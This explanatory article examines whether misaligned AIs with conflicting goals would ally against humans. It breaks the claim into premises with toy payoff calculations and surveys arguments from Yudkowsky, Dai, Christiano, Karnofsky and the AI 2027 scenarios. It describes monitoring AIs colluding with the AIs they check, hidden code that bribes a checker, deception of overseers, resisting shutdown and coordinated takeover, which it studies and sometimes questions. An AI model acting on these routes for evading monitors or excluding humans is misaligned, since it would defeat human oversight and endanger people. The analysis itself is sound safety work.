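# Would misaligned AIs ally against humanity?

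## The claim and what it assumes

The alliance claim is that AI systems with different and conflicting goals would side with one another against humans. The reasoning is that humans are the weaker party, can shut down all of the AIs, and hold resources that all of the AIs could use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if two AIs can reach their goals more easily by working together at humans' expense, it is rational for them to do so. The argument is theoretical. Its defenders reason from what a capable agent would have cause to do, since nobody has yet observed how powerful AIs with opposed goals would divide resources and control.

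The claim matters because many people take comfort in the prospect of many different AIs. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one AGI (artificial general intelligence) or several will shape the future, includes the suggestion that worlds with several tend to be safer for humanity than worlds with one. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses a similar hope, that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to that hope. Some safety methods rest on the same idea and use one AI to catch another misbehaving. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), these methods depend on the AIs having different objectives, and collusion undermines them immediately.

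If the alliance claim is true, having many different AIs does not protect humans. The AIs might check each other's power in their own affairs and still act toward humans like a single unchecked government, a comparison made by Bayesian Investor.

### Two AIs and a switch

Suppose one AI system wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. (The pair comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, by way of Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023).) Humans own the world's steel mills, say a hundred of them, and can switch either AI off. Either AI would lose a fight against everyone else, but the two together would beat the humans. In that sense, humans are the weaker party even though they have the off switch.

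"Wants" is shorthand here. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky prefers the word "aim" and explains it with Deep Blue, the chess computer. Deep Blue chose moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate, without desiring checkmate the way a person desires food. Similarly, the paperclip AI wants paperclips in the sense that it picks whatever actions it calculates will lead to more of them.

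Both AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers and users did not intend and would not accept. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls an AI misaligned if its goals differ at all from what its designers want, while one of several definitions in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) requires that the AI optimize for undesirable effects in the real world. If any difference is enough, an AI with a harmless quirk that its designers never planned would count as misaligned, but the alliance claim is not about such an AI.

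The paperclip AI's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to make paperclips. Acquiring steel is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals share many instrumental ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists self-preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition as goals that a sufficiently intelligent AI is likely to adopt almost whatever its final goal is. The paperclip AI and the staple AI would use steel for different things, but both want it, and both want to stay switched on so that they can keep making their products.

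The example is a very small multipolar world, in which several powerful AIs are under no single control and none can defeat all the others. In a unipolar world, by contrast, one AI dominates. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes a multipolar route to catastrophe, in which many misaligned systems of comparable ability compete and coordinate in complicated ways. By that paper's test, the outcome is a catastrophe if humans have been left out, regardless of how the AIs get on with each other.

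Takeover means a move after which humans can no longer correct, shut down or overrule the AIs. It need not involve killing anyone. Karnofsky's definition of defeating humanity, in the same Cold Takes piece, includes "containing" people so that they cannot interfere. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on the human power to override AIs, describes a less visible version in which people formally keep the override but can never use it. Exclusion is narrower than takeover, and means an agreement among AIs that divides control or resources and gives humans no share, such as fifty mills for the paperclip AI, fifty for the staple AI and none for anyone else. Takeover can happen without exclusion if the AIs end human control but leave humans ten mills to live on.

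### Deals without friendship

None of this requires the AIs to like each other or share any ultimate goals. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes several reasons why an AI might help another AI escape human control. One is a deal, in which an AI plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) in some code so that a later model with quite different goals can escape, and expects a share of the power in return. Another is that AIs trained in similar ways may want similar things, so an AI could advance its own goals by helping another, without a deal. An AI could also have a basic loyalty to AIs as a group, and be glad to see them in charge whatever they did next.

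The alliance claim concerns only the AIs that have neither similar values nor any such loyalty. The paperclip AI would melt down every staple on earth for wire. It sides with the staple AI because it expects to make more paperclips with half the mills than by working under people who can turn it off, and it would switch sides if that expectation changed. So the claim depends on the AIs' interests and on whether they can rely on each other's promises.

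### The six premises

The example takes for granted that both AIs are misaligned and capable enough to matter. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith points out that anyone who predicts a coordinated takeover must also explain, among other things, why the AIs can coordinate, why coordinating is in their interest, and why they would choose each other over an arrangement that leaves some humans with a real share of power. Broken down further, the alliance claim depends on six premises.

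1. The AIs share an interest in ending human control. Suppose the paperclip AI would make a million paperclips if left alone, but there is a one-in-five chance that humans switch it off before it makes any. It then expects 800,000, and the missing 200,000 are what the switch costs it. The staple AI can do the same sum in staples. Clark argues that the human override puts a cost of this kind on any goal that the agent treats as settled and that does not itself depend on human welfare. A cost is not yet a reason to act, though. Where the AI has no way of reducing it that is worth the trouble, Clark calls it a regret, and where such a way exists, an incentive.

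2. Each AI regards humans as the main threat. Scholars of international relations use the word balancing for joining others against the most threatening party, and bandwagoning for joining the threatening party itself. Which word fits depends on who looks dangerous. If the staple AI fears the human switch most, then siding with the paperclip AI is balancing. If it fears the paperclip AI most, then the very same move is bandwagoning, and balancing would mean going to the humans. Under the alliance claim both AIs put humans at the top of the list and balance against them.

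3. The coalition of AIs does not break up at once. A self-enforcing coalition is a winning group in which no smaller group can profitably and lastingly throw out the rest. If the two AIs are equally strong, neither can throw the other out, and the pair passes the test. If the paperclip AI is much stronger, it can take the staple AI's fifty mills the day after the humans lose theirs. The staple AI can see that coming, and then it has little reason to join.

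4. The AIs gain more from exclusion than from trade with humans. With humans out of the way, splitting the hundred mills is a constant-sum game, one in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Trade can leave everyone better off, so there is something to compare. Say a deal with humans would leave humans forty mills and give each AI thirty. Exclusion gives each AI fifty, less the cost of the takeover. So exclusion pays if the takeover costs each AI less than twenty mills' worth of steel, and the margin shrinks by whatever human work and cooperation would have added to each AI's thirty.

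5. Humans cannot outbid the AIs. They could try to turn one AI into an informer, an AI that reveals other AIs' plans to humans in return for safety or reward. Julian Stastny and two co-authors propose something close to this in *Making deals with early schemers*: pay misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate, at a stage when they are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. On the alliance claim such offers fail, because the other AI can offer more or can make its offer easier to believe. A human promise of sixty mills is worth thirty to the staple AI if it thinks the humans are as likely to break their word as to keep it. A promise of forty-five from the paperclip AI, at ninety percent confidence, is worth about forty.

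6. Some AI is willing to move first. If the paperclip AI acts and the staple AI does not follow, humans switch the paperclip AI off and it gets nothing, so each AI may prefer to wait for the other. Rivalry between them could also work the other way. One possibility raised in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) is that one of two misaligned AIs confronts humans early in order to get an advantage over its rival.

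A person can accept some of these assumptions and reject others. For example, they might be sure that every misaligned AI would prefer a world without the switch, but doubt that two such AIs could trust each other long enough to act on that preference.

### Joint attack, silence and peaceful division

People who discuss AIs "ganging up" on humans often mean different events, and the premises are more relevant to some of these than to others.

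A joint attack is the most literal reading of the claim. The paperclip AI disables the switch while the staple AI seizes the mills, and each does its part because it expects the other to do the same. Carlsmith calls this coordinated power-seeking and notes that the AIs don't have to talk, since each might predict what the other will do and act on that. A joint attack needs all six premises, including a coalition that lasts at least as long as the attack.

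Silent non-interference requires much less of the AIs. Here the paperclip AI attacks alone, and the staple AI, which humans had assigned to watch it, lets it happen. The silence may be part of a bargain, as in Carlsmith's example of a monitoring AI that colludes with the AI it monitors and approves behavior it can see is a grab for power. But an AI might also keep quiet without a bargain, if speaking up would bring it nothing or would lead people to scrutinize its own goals. In that case there is no coalition to break up, and the third premise hardly matters. Carlsmith also describes a case that he classes as uncoordinated but that humans could easily mistake for an alliance. One company's model goes rogue, people ask another company's model to help stop it, and that model goes rogue too, for its own reasons and without expecting any help.

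A peaceful division that leaves humans out need not involve an attack. The AIs come to run the mills, settle their disputes with each other, and at some point agree on a split in which no human has a say. Suppose the two AIs quarrel over the hundred mills, each has an even chance of winning a war for all of them, and each would lose ten mills' worth of steel by fighting. Fighting is then worth forty mills to each (half of a hundred, minus ten). Both AIs prefer any split that gives each of them more than forty, so the paperclip AI's share can lie anywhere between forty and sixty. Political scientists who study war call the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting the bargaining range. The definition allows humans to be one of the sides, but the fifth premise, that humans cannot outbid the AIs, excludes them.

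In his Cold Takes piece, Karnofsky says AIs with different aims might defeat humanity together and then divide up the world by fighting over it or making a deal. Which of these happens makes little difference to humans, but an AI that expects to lose the later fight gains much less by joining the attack.

The distinction also affects what would count as evidence and which defenses could work. A monitoring AI that fails to report another AI has shown that it will stay silent, but not that it would join an attack. Paying informers could help against a secret plot, and perhaps against silence, since it gives the silent AI a reason to speak. It would do little against a division that the AIs negotiate openly, because informers would have no secret to reveal.

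## Where the argument has been made, and in what form

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which many people know through the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, is an early story of AIs allying against humanity. In both, the United States puts its nuclear weapons under the control of a computer, Colossus, which soon detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and demands a line to it. In the film, the two start with simple arithmetic, reach mathematics that their makers cannot follow, and then talk in a language of their own. When the two governments cut the line in alarm, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments give in too late to save one of the targets. The machines join into a single system, which announces that it will now run the world.

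The plot covers several steps that the alliance claim needs. The humans threaten something both machines want, and the machines already control the missiles, so they risk little by moving first. But Colossus and Guardian have compatible goals, because both governments built their machines to prevent war, and one system in charge of both arsenals does that better than two. Nothing in the story explains why machines with conflicting goals would ally.

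Later writers have tried to explain why misaligned AIs would ally against humanity. Some rely on abilities that humans lack, such as reading another AI's code well enough to know whether it will keep a promise. Others assume only the kind of self-interest that leads two employees to rob their employer together. All of them offer arguments or imagined scenarios.

### Merging and reading each other's code

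In *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the company working for its owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than trading. By merging he meant something like creating a third AI to pursue the goals of both.

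In the earlier example, the paperclip AI and the staple AI would build a successor, give it the hundred mills, and stop existing as separate parties. After that neither could betray the other, which solves the problem of enforcing a bargain. But they would still have to agree on how to split the mills and write that split into the successor's goal. If the successor valued a mill's worth of paperclips and a mill's worth of staples equally, it would have no preference among the possible splits, and if it valued paperclips even slightly more, it would use all hundred mills for paperclips.

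Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, and drew two conclusions. The first was that AIs that can merge don't need property laws among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would need such laws, and would therefore respect human property too. The second was that an AI humans can shut down or alter seemingly couldn't merge with one that humans can't correct in the same way, so it would lose a competitive advantage. By the same reasoning, AIs that had escaped human correction would make the best partners for one another, and they would leave out the AIs that people had made safe.

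Dai's argument supports two of the premises, that a coalition of AIs would last and that humans couldn't bargain their way into it. He does not argue in either piece that AIs would want to act against humans. He assumes that AIs' goals can be combined, but today's AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can yet reliably identify the goals of one, let alone combine the goals of two.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the claim its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. In items 34 and 35, he answers people who hope to stay safe by having many AIs, a scheme he considers unworkable. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, hosts a later edition.

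Item 34 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" describes a multipolar world of humanity and twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human), each with a different goal. He writes that its natural equilibrium looks like "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium is an arrangement in which no party can do better by changing only its own behavior. Humans are left out, he says, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, which they would need to do if the AIs' agreements depend on each party checking how the others will behave.

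Yudkowsky calls this equilibrium obvious but does not derive it, and there could be others. Suppose that twenty equally strong AIs hold five mills each and that any eleven of them could defeat the other nine. Those eleven would get just over nine mills each by throwing out the nine, which is the same kind of reason the twenty had for throwing out the humans. Reading each other's code may help the twenty keep their agreement, but it would also help the eleven keep theirs.

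Item 35 describes a scenario in which people ask one AI to design nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) and a second AI to check the designs for danger. The people don't know that the designer wants staples and the checker wants paperclips. The designer can't tell what the checker wants, so it commits to sharing half the universe with any agent that checks its designs and lets them through. The checker verifies that the commitment is real and approves the dangerous design.

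The weak point is the designer's promise to share, because once the checker has approved the design, the designer no longer needs the checker and has an ordinary reason to keep everything. Yudkowsky relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as though it were deciding what its reasoning produces everywhere, including in others' predictions of it. A designer that reasons this way keeps its promise, because a checker that foresaw a broken promise would never have approved the design. But the checker has to be able to see that the designer reasons this way, and Yudkowsky says this requirement rules out AIs of human-level intelligence.

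He also gives a simpler version that doesn't rely on decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. This superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, and a superhuman checker can see that it will. Approving the design starts the process that gives the checker its share, so neither AI has to keep a promise later. The checker still has to understand the code better than the human overseers do, but it no longer has to understand the designer.

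The checker may not need to be very sure that the designer will share the spoils. Suppose honest reporting earns the checker five mills' worth of steel, and half the spoils is worth fifty. Ignoring the risk that humans catch both AIs, the checker does better by approving if it thinks it has more than a one-in-ten chance of getting its half. So the argument may hold even if the checker can't inspect the designer perfectly. The bribe fails if the checker thinks betrayal is nearly certain, as it might if it can't read the designer at all.

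Item 35 is also conditional. Yudkowsky says that schemes for playing AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, which leaves open whether such schemes work before then. He also says that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents could "probably" act as one agent.

Other parts of *AGI Ruin* argue for some of the remaining premises. A paperclip-making AI that leaves people alive gives up the atoms they are made of, which is a reason to exclude them rather than share with them. An AI with bad goals would show no sign of them until it was almost certain to win, which addresses when somebody moves first. In these two items, Yudkowsky assumes that each superintelligence would fear humans more than it fears the other nineteen. This is an odd assumption, since at that stage the other nineteen are much more dangerous than people.

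### Ordinary self-interest

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how human control could also collapse without any agreement between AIs. Training an AI means searching through a huge number of possible behaviors for ones that score well. Some of the AIs this search finds may seek influence for its own sake, and they'll score well too, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen, though he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

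In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking AIs make themselves useful while society is working normally, earning money for their owners and giving policy advice that looks sensible. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. Eventually people depend on so many automated systems that they couldn't recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many fail at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then causes a few systems to misbehave, and more follow as the disruption grows. At that point the influence-seeking AIs have more to gain from controlling what is left after the catastrophe than from continuing to make themselves useful.

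Their incentives flip when the collapse of human institutions becomes likely enough. Suppose the staple AI gets ten mills by behaving well if the institutions survive, and nothing if they collapse. If it turns on the humans, it gets forty mills if the institutions collapse, and nothing if they survive, because the humans then switch it off. It gets more mills on average by turning once the chance of collapse exceeds 20 percent. A cyberattack that raises its estimate of that chance from 5 to 30 percent is enough to make it turn, and every other AI that sees it turn raises its own estimate.

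This version gives reasons to think that AIs share an interest in ending human control, and an outside shock takes the place of a first mover. Like Carlsmith's uncoordinated case, it requires neither a lasting coalition nor a treaty that excludes humans. One commenter on *What failure looks like* raised the possibility that AIs could merge their goals and so run a whole country's economy as one. Christiano replied that this would make the risks he was describing worse without changing their broad outline.

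Holden Karnofsky is more tentative. He thinks it is unclear whether AIs would share many goals, and whether they would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. He gives each a reasonably high probability if companies develop all the AIs by very similar methods. Some of that probability covers AIs that want the same things, which would cooperate even if the alliance claim were false.

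Karnofsky's examples of how AIs might coordinate are mundane, such as opening their own email accounts and writing to each other. But a human could pose as an AI, write to them and ask about the plans. More advanced methods have the same problem, because a tool that lets one AI check another's sincerity might also let the overseers check it.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors assume even less in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they argue that collusion is rational for two AIs if it makes their goals easier to reach. This version doesn't require the AIs to read each other's code or build a successor. The conditional claim is hard to dispute because all of the difficult premises are in its condition. Working together makes the AIs' goals easier to reach only if they can rely on each other, humans can't offer a better deal, and the partnership lasts long enough to benefit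 them.

### The two deals in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In both of the scenario's endings, a misaligned Chinese AI called DeepCent-2 makes a secret deal with the leading American AI, though the two deals are quite different.

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps using an AI, Agent-4, that its safety team suspects. Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 covers for Agent-4 when it is supposed to be monitoring it. The two have the same goals, so their collusion doesn't depend on the claim that AIs with different goals would ally. The scenario relies on that claim in 2028, when DeepCent-2 appears. Its misaligned goals are somewhat different from Agent-5's, and AI 2027 notes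 that the two therefore "aren't trivially allies", but they agree to support each other against the humans.

Each AI then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by giving the AIs factories and a large role in the armed forces, and by the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty, under which a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 will replace them both. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, though people think it will look after America and China. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

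AI 2027 gives the agreement between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 a single sentence in its main text, and later says the two AIs compromised because they didn't want to fight each other. That explains why they would settle, but not why DeepCent-2, which starts as the weaker AI, would rather settle with Agent-5 than warn the humans about it.

In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and eventually builds Safer-4, which really serves the committee of executives and officials in charge of it. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without China's knowledge. It admits, in a way it could later deny, that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 can do almost anything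 it likes on Earth, and for a few more percent of the resources it can also have the Chinese government overthrown. DeepCent-2 tells China a cover story about a peace treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House.

In this ending, the misaligned AI DeepCent-2 betrays the humans it works for by making a deal with an aligned AI and the humans on its side, because theirs is the best offer available. The premise that humans cannot outbid the AIs fails here, at least for the Americans, because they have an AI that bargains honestly for them.

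Both endings enforce the bargain the same way. The two AIs together design Consensus-1 and new hardware for it, and both countries gradually replace their old chips. In the slowdown version, enforcing the treaty takes priority over any later order or retraining, and the new chips can't run anything else. In the scenario's example, one side cheats when the swap is 30 percent complete. It then has to fight the 30 percent of its own machines that are bound to the treaty, plus everything on the other side. If the sides are equal and strength depends on the number of chips, that is 70 against 130.

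The protection is weaker when the sides are unequal. Late in 2027 in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If the stronger side cheats after replacing a fraction *r* of its chips, it has 5(1 − *r*) left against 5*r* + 1, so it still wins if *r* is below 0.4. For the first two-fifths of the swap, the treaty doesn't protect the weaker side, which is relying on the stronger one to prefer a settlement to a war it would win with some losses.

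The device also assumes that two AIs can build a third that faithfully carries the goals of both. The AI Futures Project says this is impossible today but will become easy once superintelligences can be aligned. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, doubts this, arguing that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture and might be impractical to extract in the time available, so the two AIs might prefer to fight. It also raises the possibility of a contract resembling Russian roulette, in which chance decides which AI is eliminated. An even lottery over the hundred mills is worth fifty to each AI, the same as an equal split, and requires no successor. But the AIs would still need some way to make the loser accept the result.

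The scenario acknowledges that much of it is guesswork, comparing the task of predicting the strategy of AIs more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Its deals are best read as worked examples of how an alliance could hold, since a scenario can't show that one is likely.

People have argued about whether misaligned AIs would ally against humanity in the comments on Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), which answers a critique of the AI 2027 scenario by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin's case relies on defensive technology. One commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that AIs would have to produce those defenses, and that all the best AIs in the scenario are in the same coalition, so they could produce bad defenses or none. Lukas Finnveden argued for the alliance claim without assuming any special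 technology. He wrote that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be both motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

A commenter, GideonF, replied that one of three misaligned AIs might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80 percent of everything. A three-way split among the AIs would give each about 33 percent. If that split is certain to hold and the side with the humans would win, the human offer is better as long as the AI thinks the humans are more than about 42 percent likely to keep their promise. Finnveden agreed that his claim was not certain, but thought humanity was unlikely to make a credible offer on that scale. Thane Ruthenis went further and argued that unaided humans can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence at all.

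### Scenarios published in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a closer race, in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. It, too, has a treaty enforced by an AI called Consensus-1. According to one reader's summary, posted under the piece on the online forum LessWrong, Consensus-1 limits Agent-4 to 25 percent of the resources in space and another AI, Deep-2, to 50 percent. The rest is distributed through human arrangements such as companies and sales. On that account, the treaty does not exclude humans, who are left with about a quarter.

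A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the scenario was right about the pressure that makes misaligned AIs cooperate, but called the idea that humans remain in control an illusion. A quarter of the resources would be worth much less to people if an AI they couldn't overrule decided what they could do with them.

Kokotajlo's team also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan as a verified deal between the US and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AIs rapidly build ever better AIs. The ban would delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare. The two governments would make this deal themselves, years before any superintelligence could secretly make a different one.

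### The versions compared

Dai's merger, both of Yudkowsky's items and the *AI 2027* treaties require AIs that can inspect or rebuild each other in ways people can't. The arguments from Christiano, Karnofsky and Bengio's group require only AIs that can recognize what is in their interest. Those arguments could apply sooner, but they include less explanation of why AIs with opposed goals would trust each other.

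| Version | What brings the AIs together | Stage and abilities needed | Argues for or illustrates | Takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | The same purpose, preventing war | As soon as they control nuclear weapons | Humans as main threat; a first mover | Trust between the machines |
| Dai | Cheap coordination, especially merging | AIs that can build a joint successor | A lasting coalition; humans unable to join | A shared interest in acting against humans |
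| *AGI Ruin*, hosted by MIRI | Verified commitments | Superhuman reading of code | Exclusion over sharing; humans unable to join | Humans as main threat; no smaller winning group |
| Christiano | A shock that changes every AI's incentives at once | Heavy dependence on automation | Shared interest; a first mover | Many influence-seeking AIs |
| Karnofsky | Similar development, ordinary communication | Roughly human-level abilities | Coordination as reasonably probable | Trust between the AIs |
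| Bengio and co-authors | Goals that are easier to reach together | No special ability | Collusion as rational if it pays | That it does pay |
| AI Futures Project, race ending | Avoiding a war with each other | Superintelligence, jointly designed successor | A lasting coalition | DeepCent-2 preferring Agent-5 to humans |
| AI Futures Project, slowdown ending | The best offer for a weaker misaligned AI | Superintelligence, jointly designed successor | Enforceable deals; some humans able to outbid | An aligned American AI |

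## Why different goals could produce a shared interest in removing human control

Many versions of the alliance claim assume that misaligned AIs would share an interest in ending human control. The usual support for this assumption is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro proposed an early version for AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in 2012. The evidence is almost entirely theoretical, consisting of reasoning about idealized agents and a family of theorems, along with a few experiments in which simple AIs learned the wrong goal.

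In a draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow explains the reasoning with an imagined superintelligence, Sia, whose final desires nobody knows. Sia is more likely to satisfy those desires if it stays alive, whatever they are, so it probably wants to survive. It probably also wants to keep its present desires, because it would stop working toward them if they changed. Omohundro and Bostrom reach similar conclusions, and also expect such an agent to want to improve itself and acquire resources.

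People can switch off an AI that wants to make paperclips, retrain it to make something else, keep it from upgrading itself, and refuse it steel. It therefore has a reason to want human control to end, and an AI that wants to make staples has a similar reason. The weak step in the argument is treating these similar reasons as a shared one. The paperclip AI wants to stay on, but it cares whether the staple AI stays on only if that affects the number of paperclips. Wanting the same thing can also make two parties rivals, as when two people bid for the same house.

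### What the AIs can share and what they have to divide

AIs with different goals can all have some of these things at once. If humans can't shut down or retrain any AI, the paperclip AI's safety doesn't reduce the staple AI's. But the AIs have to divide energy, chips and territory, since a chip running the paperclip AI isn't running the staple AI. Self-improvement is a mixed case because both AIs can use the same algorithm, but each has a reason to keep it from the other.

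Even avoiding shutdown is a shared interest only if the AIs have to achieve it together. Suppose humans have a separate off switch for each AI. The paperclip AI would then do best by disabling its own switch and leaving the other AI's switch in human hands, because a rival that humans can still control is less able to take its steel.

If one switch controls both AIs, the paperclip AI can't get rid of it without freeing the staple AI too. In the earlier example, the paperclip AI could make a million paperclips, but expected only 800,000 because of a one-in-five chance that humans would switch it off. Suppose that the staple AI, once free, takes a tenth of the paperclip AI's steel. The paperclip AI then makes 900,000 paperclips and is better off. If the staple AI takes three-tenths, the paperclip AI makes 700,000 and would have been better off living with the switch. The break-even point is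 one-fifth, the same as the risk of shutdown. (Any mills that the AIs took from humans would raise the break-even point.)

The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes power-seeking, or "empowerment", as an instrumental goal common to nearly all final goals. It uses humans as an example. Evolution shaped people to have descendants, but a brain can't plan explicitly that far ahead, and gaining power is a more accessible goal that serves the same end. An AI with a distant goal would have a similar reason to build up power first and use it later. But if power means control of chips and territory, many such AIs would compete for the same things.

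### Two AIs and a coin flip

In 2022, commenters on a post by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued at length about whether this rivalry cancels the AIs' shared interest. In the post, adapted from his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler claimed that people could safely use several very capable AIs to check one another, because they could easily keep such AIs from colluding.

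Yudkowsky wrote that if twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating with each other than by all defecting, it's hubris to imagine that you can get them to defect. A skeptical commenter replied that misaligned AIs would have more or less random goals, perhaps with a shared tendency toward selfish power-seeking. The commenter concluded that they would have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans, as long as humans had any power that mattered. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs don't need similar goals, because they have something to gain by working together unless their goals are exact opposites or something equally exotic.

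The skeptic then argued that two AIs with long-run plans for the whole universe will almost certainly come into conflict, because both need power. On this view, reality is "strictly zero sum" for them, and any alliance will last only until one can overpower the other. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, replied that both AIs would rather kill all the humans and flip a coin for the universe than give the humans more time to decide to turn both of them off. Yudkowsky later endorsed TekhneMakre's replies.

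The payoffs are simple. Give each AI 1 if it gets the universe and 0 if it doesn't.

| Outcome | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staple AI gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fair coin flip is worth 0.5 to each AI, and being switched off is worth 0. The totals in the last column differ, so the game isn't constant-sum, and no rescaling of the payoffs changes that. Even a weak AI with a one percent chance of ending up with the universe would prefer that chance to being switched off.

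The result would be different for two AIs with opposite goals, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible. If the first values its own victory at 1, its enemy's victory at −1 and mutual shutdown at 0, an even chance of either AI winning is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it has no reason to prefer that gamble to shutdown. If its chance of winning is only 30 percent, the gamble is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and it would prefer that humans switch off both AIs. The skeptic thought that reversing an AI's goal would be easy, though not a useful safety strategy. Yudkowsky thought that doing so would require far more control over AIs' goals than current training methods provide.

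The skeptic accepted the arithmetic but rejected the third row of the table. If humans defeat the AIs, humans get the universe, so the total is still 1 and one of the three players always ends up with everything. The paperclip AI could ally with the staple AI against the humans, or with the humans against the staple AI, and then flip a coin with its ally for the universe. Either alliance is worth 0.5 to it. The skeptic concluded that the two alliances are equally likely before anything else is known about the players.

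The skeptic and TekhneMakre are both right about the game they describe. A constant-sum game with two players leaves no room for cooperation. With three players, two can always gain at the expense of the third, so the skeptic's model allows an alliance of AIs but gives no reason to expect it over an alliance between an AI and the humans. Late in the exchange, the two discovered that they had been making different assumptions about humans. The skeptic had been imagining humans with no power to switch anything off, because Yudkowsky's comment was about entities much smarter than people, while TekhneMakre had been imagining humans who might do it at any moment. So they disagreed largely about whether humans pose a special threat to all of the AIs, which instrumental convergence doesn't settle.

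TekhneMakre's comparison also leaves out the possibility that humans never use the switch. Suppose the chance that they will is *q*, and that if they don't, the two AIs flip their coin later anyway. Waiting is then worth (1 − *q*)/2 to each AI. An attack that succeeds with probability *p*, and gets both AIs switched off if it fails, is worth *p*/2. The AIs do better by attacking only if *p* is greater than 1 − *q*. If the risk of shutdown is 20 percent, they need more than an 80 percent chance of success. With a 60 percent chance of success, attacking is worth 0.3 to each AI and waiting is worth 0.4. The AIs share an interest in a successful takeover, but that may not be enough to make them attempt one.

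The zero in the last row also depends on an assumption, that the AI sees no value in a world that humans run without it. This is roughly true of an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, since humans will never make more than a tiny fraction of the paperclips it wants. But an AI whose goals are close to human ones might value such a world at 0.7, and it would then rather humans switched it off than flip a coin with the staple AI.

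TekhneMakre gave two other reasons why the AIs' game isn't constant-sum. One is that an AI might not value the universe in proportion to its share. If half the universe is worth 0.9 to each AI, an equal split gives them 1.8 between them, and neither has much reason to gamble for the rest. The other is that fighting uses up resources both want. The skeptic considered this loss trivial, because the conflict would be over Earth and the prize would be the galaxy.

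### Systems without long-run goals

All these calculations are about agents that have goals for the future. Drexler objects that people who study superintelligence have usually pictured it as a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. In the 2022 discussion, he described intelligence as a property, like the capacity to solve problems. A system could have a lot of it and still only do the task it is given.

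The argument for a shared interest depends heavily on how much AIs value the future. Suppose an AI gets one unit of whatever it values each day, and counts each day as γ times as important as the day before, where γ is a number from 0 up to just under 1. If humans shut it down tonight, it loses γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). That is 99 units if γ is 0.99, one unit if γ is 0.5, and nothing if γ is 0. A system that only cares about answering the current question well has no reason to care whether humans can shut it down afterward.

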